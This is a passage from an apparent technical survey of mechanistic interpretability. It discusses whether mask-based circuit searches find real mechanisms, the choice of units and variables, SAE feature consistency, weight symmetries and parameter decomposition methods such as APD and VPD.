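Chen and colleagues found those circuits by adjusting a mask, a set of switches that turn edges on or off, until the remaining network gave the right answers. With tens of thousands of switches, such a search might build a solver out of the network's parts instead of finding the one the network uses. The three-edge IOI circuit, which got the right answer from a head that normally works against it, is probably an example.

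Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that a search that replaces missing activations with zeros or averages "might simply learn a new solution". They prefer to use activations from a similar prompt with a different answer, which push the circuit towards the wrong answer.

Their measurements on IOI fit the objection. DiscoGP's circuit chose the right name 93% of the time, almost as often as Edge Pruning's (95%). But the KL divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the full model's, which is 0 when they are identical, was 6.7 for DiscoGP and 0.17 for Edge Pruning. DiscoGP's circuit also favoured the right name by a margin of 8.75, while Wang and colleagues measured a margin of 3.56 for the intact model on their own prompts. Some difference is unsurprising, because DiscoGP is not designed to match the model's probabilities.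 Still, a circuit with more than twice the model's margin probably computes the answer somewhat differently.

Masking some of its weights can make even an untrained network perform a task well. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) found that large networks with random weights contain subnetworks whose accuracy approaches that of a trained network. The weights themselves were never changed, so this accuracy came from the choice of which ones to keep. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, obtained a similar result for translation. With pretrained word embeddings, a masked random one-layer transformer reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

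These masks switched individual weights, which far outnumber edges, so a mask over GPT-2 small's 32,500 edges has much less freedom. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that its edge masks perfectly recovered the correct circuits in two networks compiled from short programs. But compiled networks probably contain little apart from the program, so the search had few other components from which to build a different circuit.

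One check is to run the same search on a random network. *Break It Down* (2023), which studied whether networks solve tasks by dividing them into subtasks, did this by repeating its mask training on randomly initialised models. If the masks had worked equally well there, the subnetworks found in the trained models would not have been evidence of what those models had learned.

Methods other than masks raise the same concern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which circuit searches in toy models, causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders produced plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics detected signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

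Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same trained network doesn't replace this check. Each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, which shows that ACDC selected useful edges. But a circuit that a mask search built from scratch would also outperform random circuits.

### A network that does run several algorithms

Small networks trained on modular addition are a clear case of real parallel mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks represented the numbers as points on circles, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and the whole number $k$ can differ between circles.

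Some networks used what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two points:

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the midpoint reveals the sum. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer $c$ are

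$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both algorithms give the correct answer the highest score. But Pizza's scores also depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$, so one can distinguish the algorithms without cutting a circuit out of the network.

The extra factor also shows why a network might run several copies of Pizza. If $a$ and $b$ differ by 29, they lie almost opposite each other on the circle with $k = 1$. The factor is then about 0.03, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others. On the circle with $k = 2$, the factor is almost 1. A network that adds the scores from both circles can handle pairs that would be difficult with only one.

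Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the initial weights could determine which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. In those networks, stricter tests should still leave more than one algorithm. The complete explanation lists all the algorithms and how the network adds up their scores, and it could still be unique.

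Similar evidence exists for at least one large language model. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B by Dutta and colleagues. When the model reasoned step by step, several pathways produced the answer at the same time, each using information from a different part of the text.

### Telling the accounts apart

A transfer test is a sensible first step because it can detect a mixed task. If two circuits do well on their own prompts but fail on each other's, one should sort the prompts before comparing the circuits further. If both circuits work on all the prompts, one must then remove them together to find out whether the model uses both.

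Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits, A and B, that show how this could work. When they removed A, they also removed the 96 edges it shares with B. Removing only the edges that A doesn't share with B would be more informative.

| Edges removed from the full model | A and B are parallel routes | The model uses only A | The shared edges and the rest of the network suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | Works | Fails | Works |
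| Only in B | Works | Works | Works |
| Both sets | Fails | Fails | Works |

Removing both sets, more than 2,000 edges in all, could also damage the model in ways unrelated to either circuit. The experiment would need to compare the results with those from removing random sets of the same size, and to use replacement activations from realistic prompts instead of zeros. Self-repair could also complicate the results, since B might take over only after A is removed. Holding B's components at their original outputs would reveal this.

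Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same algorithm. One could test this with an interchange intervention, running circuit A on one sentence with some activations taken from circuit B's run on another. In IOI, these activations could come from the second occurrence of the repeated name, where Wang and colleagues found a signal that marks the name as a repeat. Suppose A runs on a sentence in which "John" occurs twice, and the signal comes from B's run on a matching sentence in which "Mary" occurs twice. If both circuits use the signal in the same way, A's answer should change from "Mary" to "John". This swap tests an intermediate step, whereas a swap near the end of the network would mostly transfer B's finished answer.

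Random-network controls test whether the search itself created the circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying the same method to several randomised networks and counting how often the result is as good as in the trained one. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. But a completely random network may be too easy to beat, because it lacks even basic information about words. The paper also suggests using partially trained networks. For IOI, one could use a saved copy of the model from early in training, when it already predicted ordinary text but still chose between the two names at random. If a mask search finds a perfect IOI circuit in that copy, finding one in the finished model is no evidence that the model uses it.

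## How does the choice of units and variables change the explanation?

Before researchers search for a circuit or swap activations, they have to decide what the network's parts are and which activations count as the same value. For example, they might treat a whole MLP block as one unit or each of its neurons as a separate unit. Philosophers have studied such choices in much simpler machines, where two sensible choices can lead to different conclusions about what the machine computes.

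### One device, two logic gates

*Content, Computation and Externalism* (Shagrir, 2001) describes an electronic device whose function depends on where one draws the line between "0" and "1". *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) gives a simpler version with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (1–3 volts), middle (3–5) or high (6–10). The output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and middle otherwise.

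| Inputs | Output | If middle counts as 1 | If middle counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is the truth table of OR and the fourth is that of AND. The remaining grouping, with middle as 1 and both low and high as 0, doesn't work because two low inputs would make 0 and 0 give 0, while a low and a high input would make 0 and 0 give 1. So the device's behaviour rules out one grouping and leaves two. The neuron in the XOR network could likewise mean "neither" or "not both".

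Shagrir's original device has two gates. If voltages above 5 volts count as 1 and those below count as 0, one gate computes AND and the other XOR, and together they add two binary digits. If the cutoff is 2.5 volts instead, both gates compute OR, and the device no longer adds.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this problem of grouping from a problem of labelling. If a gate with two voltage levels has a high output only when both inputs are high, it computes AND if high means 1, but OR if high means 0. A gate avoids this ambiguity only if swapping all 0s and 1s leaves its truth table unchanged, as with NOT. A formula from Fresco and colleagues implies that 4 of the 16 functions of two inputs have this property, but only one in 65,536 functions of five inputs. Méloux and colleagues left such swaps out of their counts.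 This seems reasonable for a network whose inputs and outputs already have agreed meanings, because relabelling a hidden neuron then changes only the descriptions of that neuron and the gates it feeds.

### What could settle the matter

One could reply that the device really computes the three-level table, and that OR and AND are just summaries of it. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, the philosophers Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo hold views of this kind. Dewhurst's version identifies a computation by its physical details. Fresco and colleagues object that this implies that two AND gates running at different voltages compute different functions. A table with three unnamed levels avoids this objection, but Shagrir argues that we still couldn't tell from it which function matters for the task.

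Piccinini holds that the right description depends on how the device interacts with its surroundings. Suppose the device's output drives a motor. If the motor turns at anything above 3 volts, middle and high outputs have the same effect, so OR is the natural description. If the motor needs at least 6 volts, AND fits better.

Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent also matters. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a post about the philosopher Frances Egan's work, Shagrir describes two ways to connect the same gate to two pressure sensors and a robot arm. In the first setup, high voltages stand for pressure and the arm moves if either sensor detects it. In the second, low voltages stand for pressure and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it. The gate should be described as OR in the first setup and AND in the second. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that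 the voltages and their effects on the arm are enough to explain this difference, without appealing to what the voltages represent. Both would choose the same description in each setup, so they disagree mainly about why it is correct.

Fresco and colleagues accept that there may be no fact about which function a device computes, and conclude that anyone who proposes one function needs an additional reason for preferring it. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them escape approaching objects. The part that merges incoming signals can be described as adding numbers or, if the signals represent logarithms, as multiplying numbers. Finding out which description is more useful requires studying what surrounds this part of the neuron.

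Researchers can do this easily in a neural network, where later layers correspond to the motor. The swaps that test a neuron's threshold also show which levels count as one value. But later layers may respond differently to all three levels, in which case neither two-level description is adequate.

### Choosing the variables

The choice of variables can matter just as much. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task in which a circuit receives two pairs of objects. It must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

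The first circuit stores whether the first pair matches (X) and whether the second pair matches (Y), then checks whether X and Y agree. The second circuit also stores X, but computes the final answer (Z) directly from all four objects and copies it to the output.

Suppose both pairs match, so that X, Y and Z are all 1 and both circuits output yes. Changing X to 0 makes the first circuit output no, but the second still outputs yes because its output depends only on Z. The second circuit therefore fails the ordinary interchange test for implementing the first circuit's algorithm.

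However, X and Z agree exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define Y in the second circuit as "X and Z agree". To change X to 0 while keeping this new Y at 1, we also have to change Z to 0. The second circuit then answers no, just as the first did, so it passes the test if we accept changing X and Z together as an intervention on X alone.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the second circuit implements the first algorithm in a minimal sense, but not that the algorithm explains the circuit well. They note that if variables can be redefined in any way, almost every network implements every algorithm for its task, as Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. Most work on language models therefore allows only linear changes of variables, such as rotations.

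### Components or neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how unit size affects the circuits that a search finds. They used five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

One version of the search used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, with 234 to 1,188 per model. The other used individual MLP neurons, with 229,376 to 350,208 per model. Li and Subramani scored the units with two methods, EAP-IG (a refinement of EAP) and RelP, which replaces EAP's gradients with a different estimate of each unit's relevance. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept on at least half of its prompts.

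They called a circuit consistent if it made up most of what the search found on individual prompts. To measure whether it was specific to its task, they set its units to zero and computed

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit. A gap near zero means that the circuits for other tasks matter as much to $A$ as its own does.

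| Units and method | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The component circuits were therefore consistent but barely specific, while the neuron circuits were specific but barely consistent. Replacing the zeros with averages led to the same conclusions.

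For components, this is partly arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23 of them. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma models, but Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 must share at least 18. A model that has lost that many blocks will probably fail at any task, so the test can hardly distinguish one task's circuit from another's.

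The neurons' low consistency is still well above chance. In random circuits, each neuron would appear on about a tenth of the prompts, and almost none would appear on half. Ablating the few neurons that do recur usually did far more damage than ablating random ones. But on IOI, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, probably because these circuits were limited to MLP neurons, while Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads.

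The two sets of results are compatible. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. If every prompt relies on the same block but on different neurons within it, the component search will find the same block each time, while the neuron search will find different neurons.

The effect of the scoring method is harder to dismiss, because changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

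### Features from sparse autoencoders

Neurons are awkward units because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They call these directions features and hope that each has a single meaning.

When Li and Subramani repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features, the circuits resembled the neuron circuits. The SAE circuits were only slightly more consistent, and their specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for the neuron circuits.

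Everyone who studies Gemma 2 2B works with the same neurons, but SAE features depend on how the SAE was trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Features also differed between seeds in other models and datasets, and they differed more with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features, than with an older design that penalises total activation.

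The size of the dictionary also affects the explanation. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some could replace a similar feature in the smaller SAE. Others improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations when added, so it had missed some information.

A larger dictionary can include features that a smaller one misses, but it can also give a single entry to what could be a combination of several features. To test whether larger dictionaries come closer to a complete list of basic features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. The second SAE split many features into simpler ones. For instance, an "Einstein" feature became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

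Song and colleagues (2025) responded that consistency between training runs should be an explicit goal, in their position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They paired features from separately trained SAEs and averaged the similarity of the pairs, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on language-model activations. This is compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, because they measured the share of features with a close match rather than the average similarity. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues made dictionaries for vision models more stable by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

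Such methods make results easier to reproduce, but a procedure that always returns the same dictionary might just be selecting the same one of several equally good dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of what the model truly uses.

### Why the level has to be fixed

Sun and Toneva argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that comparing explanations requires a choice of units, even though the same sorting procedure can run on very different machines. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described with a fixed set of variables, and call two interpretations equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other.

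They then prove a three-part theorem about what happens when the variables are not fixed in advance. It applies to any two networks that give the same outputs on a task, however differently they work inside.

1. Each network has a description with just one step, "compute the answer from the input". These two descriptions are identical.
2. One can build a third network that runs both computations side by side and averages their outputs. Both original circuits then count as correct simplified descriptions of it.
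3. If each circuit contains at least one variable that affects nothing, one can translate all the values in either circuit into values in the other without losing information.

The third part relies on the set-theoretic fact that the points of a plane, or of any higher-dimensional space, can be paired one-to-one with the points of a line. An unused variable in one circuit can therefore encode every internal value of the other. No such pairing between spaces of different dimensions is continuous, so a researcher could rule out this encoding by accepting only simple mappings. That restriction wouldn't help with the first part, which uses the simplest possible description. If explanations at any level are allowed, any two networks that behave alike share an explanation, so a researcher learns nothing about how they work by comparing them this way.

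Once the variables are fixed, the definition allows interpretations to differ by degree. The distance between two interpretations is the greatest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other. A vaguer interpretation has more implementations, which makes it harder to distinguish from competing interpretations.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation called congruity. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks have the same interpretation, each outcome should be equally likely. Over $n$ rounds with two such comparisons each, the score is

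$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $s$ counts how often the network's own variant was closer. The score is 1 if this happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

They tried this on transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

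On the IOI task, the average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The experimenter also still chooses the level of explanation, now by choosing which parts to alter to make the variants.

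### Refinement and conflict

Some of these differences are harmless. Suppose one researcher says that a network sorts a list of three numbers in descending order and checks whether the result is 3, 2, 1. Another says that it sorts the list, adds 0, 1 and 2 to the numbers in order, and checks whether the sums are equal. For a correct list, the sums are 3, 3 and 3. The second account refines the first by describing how the network does the check, so both can be true. Sun and Toneva prove that a summary of an interpretation is itself an interpretation of the network. If interpreting and summarizing each introduce an error of less than $\eta$, the summary's total error is less than $2\eta$.

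Suppose a third researcher says that the network replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, rather than sorting, and then checks for duplicates. This conflicts with the sorting account because the two assign different values to the same intermediate step. If each account places one such value at each position in the list, a single swap can distinguish between them.

| | Sorting | Counting |
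|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values for the base, 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Intermediate values for the source, 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Base after taking the first value from the source | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Predicted answer | yes | no |

Two accounts of a network can also agree at one level of detail and conflict at another. One of Sun and Toneva's other sorting algorithms checks the sorted list by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. In both this algorithm and the adding method, the network sorts the list and then checks it, but the check works differently. Someone interested only in whether the network sorts can accept either account, while someone who wants to predict the effect of changing a number in the sorted list has to find out which is right. If the list becomes 3, 2, 3, odd and even numbers still alternate, so the alternation test gives yes, but the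 sums are 3, 3 and 5, so the adding method gives no.

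## What do interchangeable weights imply for explaining one network?

Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, so some of what a researcher finds in one network's weights is arbitrary. The weights may seem a firmer starting point than neurons or SAE features because training fixes their values, but training picks only one of these equivalent settings.

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for one fixed set of weights, whereas this section concerns many sets of weights that compute the same function. The two problems are connected because a good explanation presumably shouldn't depend on anything arbitrary.

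### Rescaling, swapping and changing coordinates

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has two such units, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂), and its output is 4 times the first minus the second. The table shows three versions of this network on the input (2, 1).

| Version | Hidden activations | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 5 | 4, −1 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
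| First unit's input weights × 10, its output weight ÷ 10 | 30, 5 | 0.4, −1 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Units swapped | 5, 3 | −1, 4 | −5 + 12 = 7 |

Rescaling works on every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Swapping works because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Many language models, including GPT-2, use a smoother function called GELU, for which swapping is still exact but rescaling is not.

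Attention heads allow more freedom. To decide how much one word attends to another, a head multiplies the coordinates of a query vector by those of a key vector and adds the results. The query (2, 1) and the key (3, 4) give a score of 10. Now change every query from (q₁, q₂) to (q₁ + q₂, q₂) and every key from (k₁, k₂) to (k₁, k₂ − k₁). Both vectors become (3, 1), and the score is still 10. In general, for any invertible matrix $A$,

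$$(W_Q A)(W_K A^{-\top})^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The same trick works for the value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on. A single coordinate of a query therefore means nothing by itself.

In some transformers, one can also rotate the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, by rotating everything the layers write to it and undoing the rotation wherever they read from it. The network's output stays exactly the same if the normalisation step only divides the stream by its size, as RMSNorm does once any per-coordinate scale factors have been absorbed into the next weights. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so only rotations that leave that direction in place are guaranteed to preserve the output.

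### When a function fixes the weights

For a single attention layer without rotary position encoding, reordering the heads and changing coordinates within heads are the only exact symmetries in almost all cases. A 2025 theorem shows that two such layers that compute the same function differ only in these ways if their matrices have full rank and their heads all compute their scores differently. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends this theorem.

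Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the word's position. Tran and colleagues prove that rotating and rescaling each pair are then the only ways to change the queries and keys without changing what the head computes. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 128 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384. In grouped-query attention, where several heads share their keys and values, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that the heads in a group must also share one change of coordinates. Less is known about stacks of attention layers. Even for a simplified stack without skip connections or normalisation, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) states only that similar results are expected to hold.

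*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that the network's function determines up to swaps and rescaling. "Open" means that any weights close enough to a member of the set also belong to it, so these are not isolated cases. But the "most" in the title refers to architectures, and nobody knows what share of all possible weights the set covers.

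Many of the same architectures also have an open set of weight settings that the function does not determine, even though no unit can be removed. In Grillo and Montúfar's construction, two units in the last hidden layer, with activations p and q, are active on every input. Suppose the network's two outputs are 2p + q and p − q. One can replace the second unit with q′ = p + q and write the outputs as p + q′ and 2p − q′. A ReLU unit that is always active passes on its input unchanged, so the function does not determine whether the network computes q or p + q.

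For exceptional weights, the function may not even determine which layer does what. Grillo and Montúfar give several networks that compute min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), including these two:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂) | a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) |
| Second hidden layer | c = ReLU(a − b − 1), d = ReLU(a − 2b − 1) | c = ReLU((a − b − 1)/2), d = ReLU((a − 3b − 1)/2) |
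| Output | d − c | d − c |
| Activations on (4, 1) | 4, 1, then 2, 1 | 5, 2, then 1, 0 |
| Output on (4, 1) | −1 | −1 |

Network 2's first layer tests whether x₁ exceeds x₂ + 1. Network 1 can't do that until its second layer, because each of its first-layer units receives only one input.

### Directions in which the weights hardly matter

A trained network's weights can vary in more ways if the network only has to behave the same on its training data. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe three sources of this freedom, which they call degeneracy.

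Weights can be interchangeable when activations depend on each other. Suppose neuron h₂ is always twice h₁ on the training data. A later neuron that reads them with weights (3, 0) receives 3h₁, and with weights (1, 1) it receives h₁ + 2h₁, which is also 3h₁. Training methods that penalise large weights would push the weights towards (0.6, 1.2), the smallest pair that gives 3h₁. Weights can also be interchangeable when a layer's effects on the output depend on each other.

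The remaining source is ReLU neurons that switch on and off together. On the data, one can mix them like the always-active units p and q and undo the mixing in the next layer. One can also move parts of the output between attention heads with identical attention patterns. For instance, if two of the name movers in the IOI circuit always attended to the same words in the same proportions, which of them carried the name would be partly arbitrary.

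Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a way to measure such freedom. Take all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher, and call their volume $V(\epsilon)$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \sim \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Imagine a network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, measured from their trained values. If the loss rises by $a^2 + b^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If $b$ has no effect, the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. In simple cases like these, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights that matter.

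Bushnaq and colleagues changed this measure in two ways to make it more useful for interpretability. They replaced the training loss with the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same loss. They also kept $\epsilon$ fixed instead of letting it shrink to zero, because a trained network contains some noise that doesn't need explaining. They call twice the resulting $\lambda$ the effective parameter count.

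The count depends on how much noise one tolerates. Suppose changing a weight by $w$ raises the loss by $0.01w^2 + w^4$. The two terms are equal when $w$ is 0.1 and the loss has risen by 0.0002. If the tolerance is far above that rise, the $w^4$ term dominates and the weight counts as half a parameter, but if it is far below, the $w^2$ term dominates and the weight counts as one. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance as an open problem.

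They propose rewriting a network in a form that stays the same whichever of the interchangeable weights are used. They show that, for ReLU networks, one can choose new coordinates so that each degree of freedom from dependent activations or synchronised neurons removes at least one interaction between adjacent layers. Fewer interactions should make a network easier to understand, which is a reason to try the approach but doesn't prove that it finds the right parts.

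### Why other weights matter to a network that has only one set

One could object that a trained network has only one set of weights, so nobody needs to explain a version in which some neuron is ten times larger.

The usual answer is that an explanation describes a convention of notation, rather than the network itself, if it changes when the weights change but the function does not. For example, on the input (2, 1), "The first unit's activation is 3" is true of the original two-unit network but false of the rescaled one, while "The first unit adds 12 to the output" is true of both.

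Taken literally, however, this requirement is too strong. Networks 1 and 2 compute the same function, so they would need the same explanation. So would two networks that both check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, even if one sorts the list and the other counts how often each number appears. Explanations would then describe only what a network computes, not how. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They require an explanation to match a network's weights, and note that this is stricter than matching its behaviour.

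The two positions are compatible if one separates changes of notation from changes of mechanism. After a rescaling, a swap or a change of coordinates, one can translate every intermediate result into the old notation, and the effects of interventions carry over. No such translation exists between Networks 1 and 2. The first layer of Network 1 gives the activations (3, 0) for both (3, −1) and (3, −2). The first layer of Network 2 gives (2, 3) and (1, 4) for these inputs, so it keeps information that Network 1 has lost. An explanation should stay the same under a translation, but it may differ between these two networks.

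Near-symmetries are harder to classify. In the example where h₂ is always twice h₁, suppose h₁ is 1. The later neuron receives 3 whether its weights are (3, 0) or (1, 1). Setting h₂ to zero leaves this value at 3 with the weights (3, 0) but reduces it to 1 with the weights (1, 1). An ablation study would therefore include h₂ in the circuit for the second network but not the first, even though the two networks behave identically on all the training data. The later neuron would also receive different values in the two networks on a new input where h₂ was not twice h₁. Whether the choice between the two sets of weights is a convention therefore depends on which inputs and interventions the explanation is supposed to cover.

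Treating rescaled or reordered versions of a network as equivalent still doesn't make its explanation unique. Alice's and Bob's explanations of the XOR network, for example, both apply to all such versions.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Most interpretability methods look for structure in the activations. Braun and colleagues instead split the weights into components that add up to the original network. Such a split is far from unique. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

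$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W$ can be split into three matrices that each keep one column, or into two that each keep one row. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) penalizes splits that need many components at once. If only one input is active at a time, the column split is better, because each input needs only one column, while the third input needs both rows. If all three inputs are always active, the row split is better, because it uses two components instead of three. The better split under APD therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

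APD also optimizes for simple components, ideally rank-one matrices, which each read from one direction and write to one direction. During training, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for each input, and adjusts those components until they reproduce the network's output without the others.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer. One network compressed 5 inputs, few of them active at once, into 2 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Standard matrix factorisation could find at most 2 components, but APD found one for each input. These components pointed in nearly the same directions as the columns of the weight matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 11% too short. With 40 inputs and 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996.

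Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one per input. APD found a component for each function, though some components also contained part of a second function. This overlap was more common when the same computation was spread over two layers.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with a method that tests components by ablating them at random. The new method recovered the expected mechanisms in toy models more accurately than APD, avoided the shrinkage and worked on slightly larger networks.

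*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a third method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD also searches for the combinations of ablations that do the most damage. The components it marks as unimportant on an input must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

This rule excludes some explanations that would pass a weaker test. Suppose each training example had its own component, built to give the right output on that example alone. Keeping only the relevant component would reproduce the network perfectly, but the collection would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. VPD's rule also requires the other components to be harmless when they are switched back on, and in this case they would not be. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found with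 masks did not have to meet this requirement, since everything outside them was always fully off.

VPD used about 10,000 rank-one components, and an average of 205 mattered at each word position. Many of them had recognisable roles. For example, one pair made the model attend to recent words. The pair acted across several heads in layer 1, although a standard analysis would probably assign this behaviour to head 1, which attends most strongly to the previous word.

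The decomposition is still only approximate. With random ablations of the unimportant components, the language model predicted text about as well as it had after 27% of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging ablations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a lot. Complete robustness may be an unrealistic requirement, because a search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in parts that the network hardly uses.

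### Do separate runs find the same parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran VPD several times with different random seeds. They matched each component in one run to the most similar component in another, then averaged the similarities.

| | Average similarity between trained runs | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that components read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Directions that components write | 0.48 | 0.13 |
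| Whole components | 0.28 | 0.01 |

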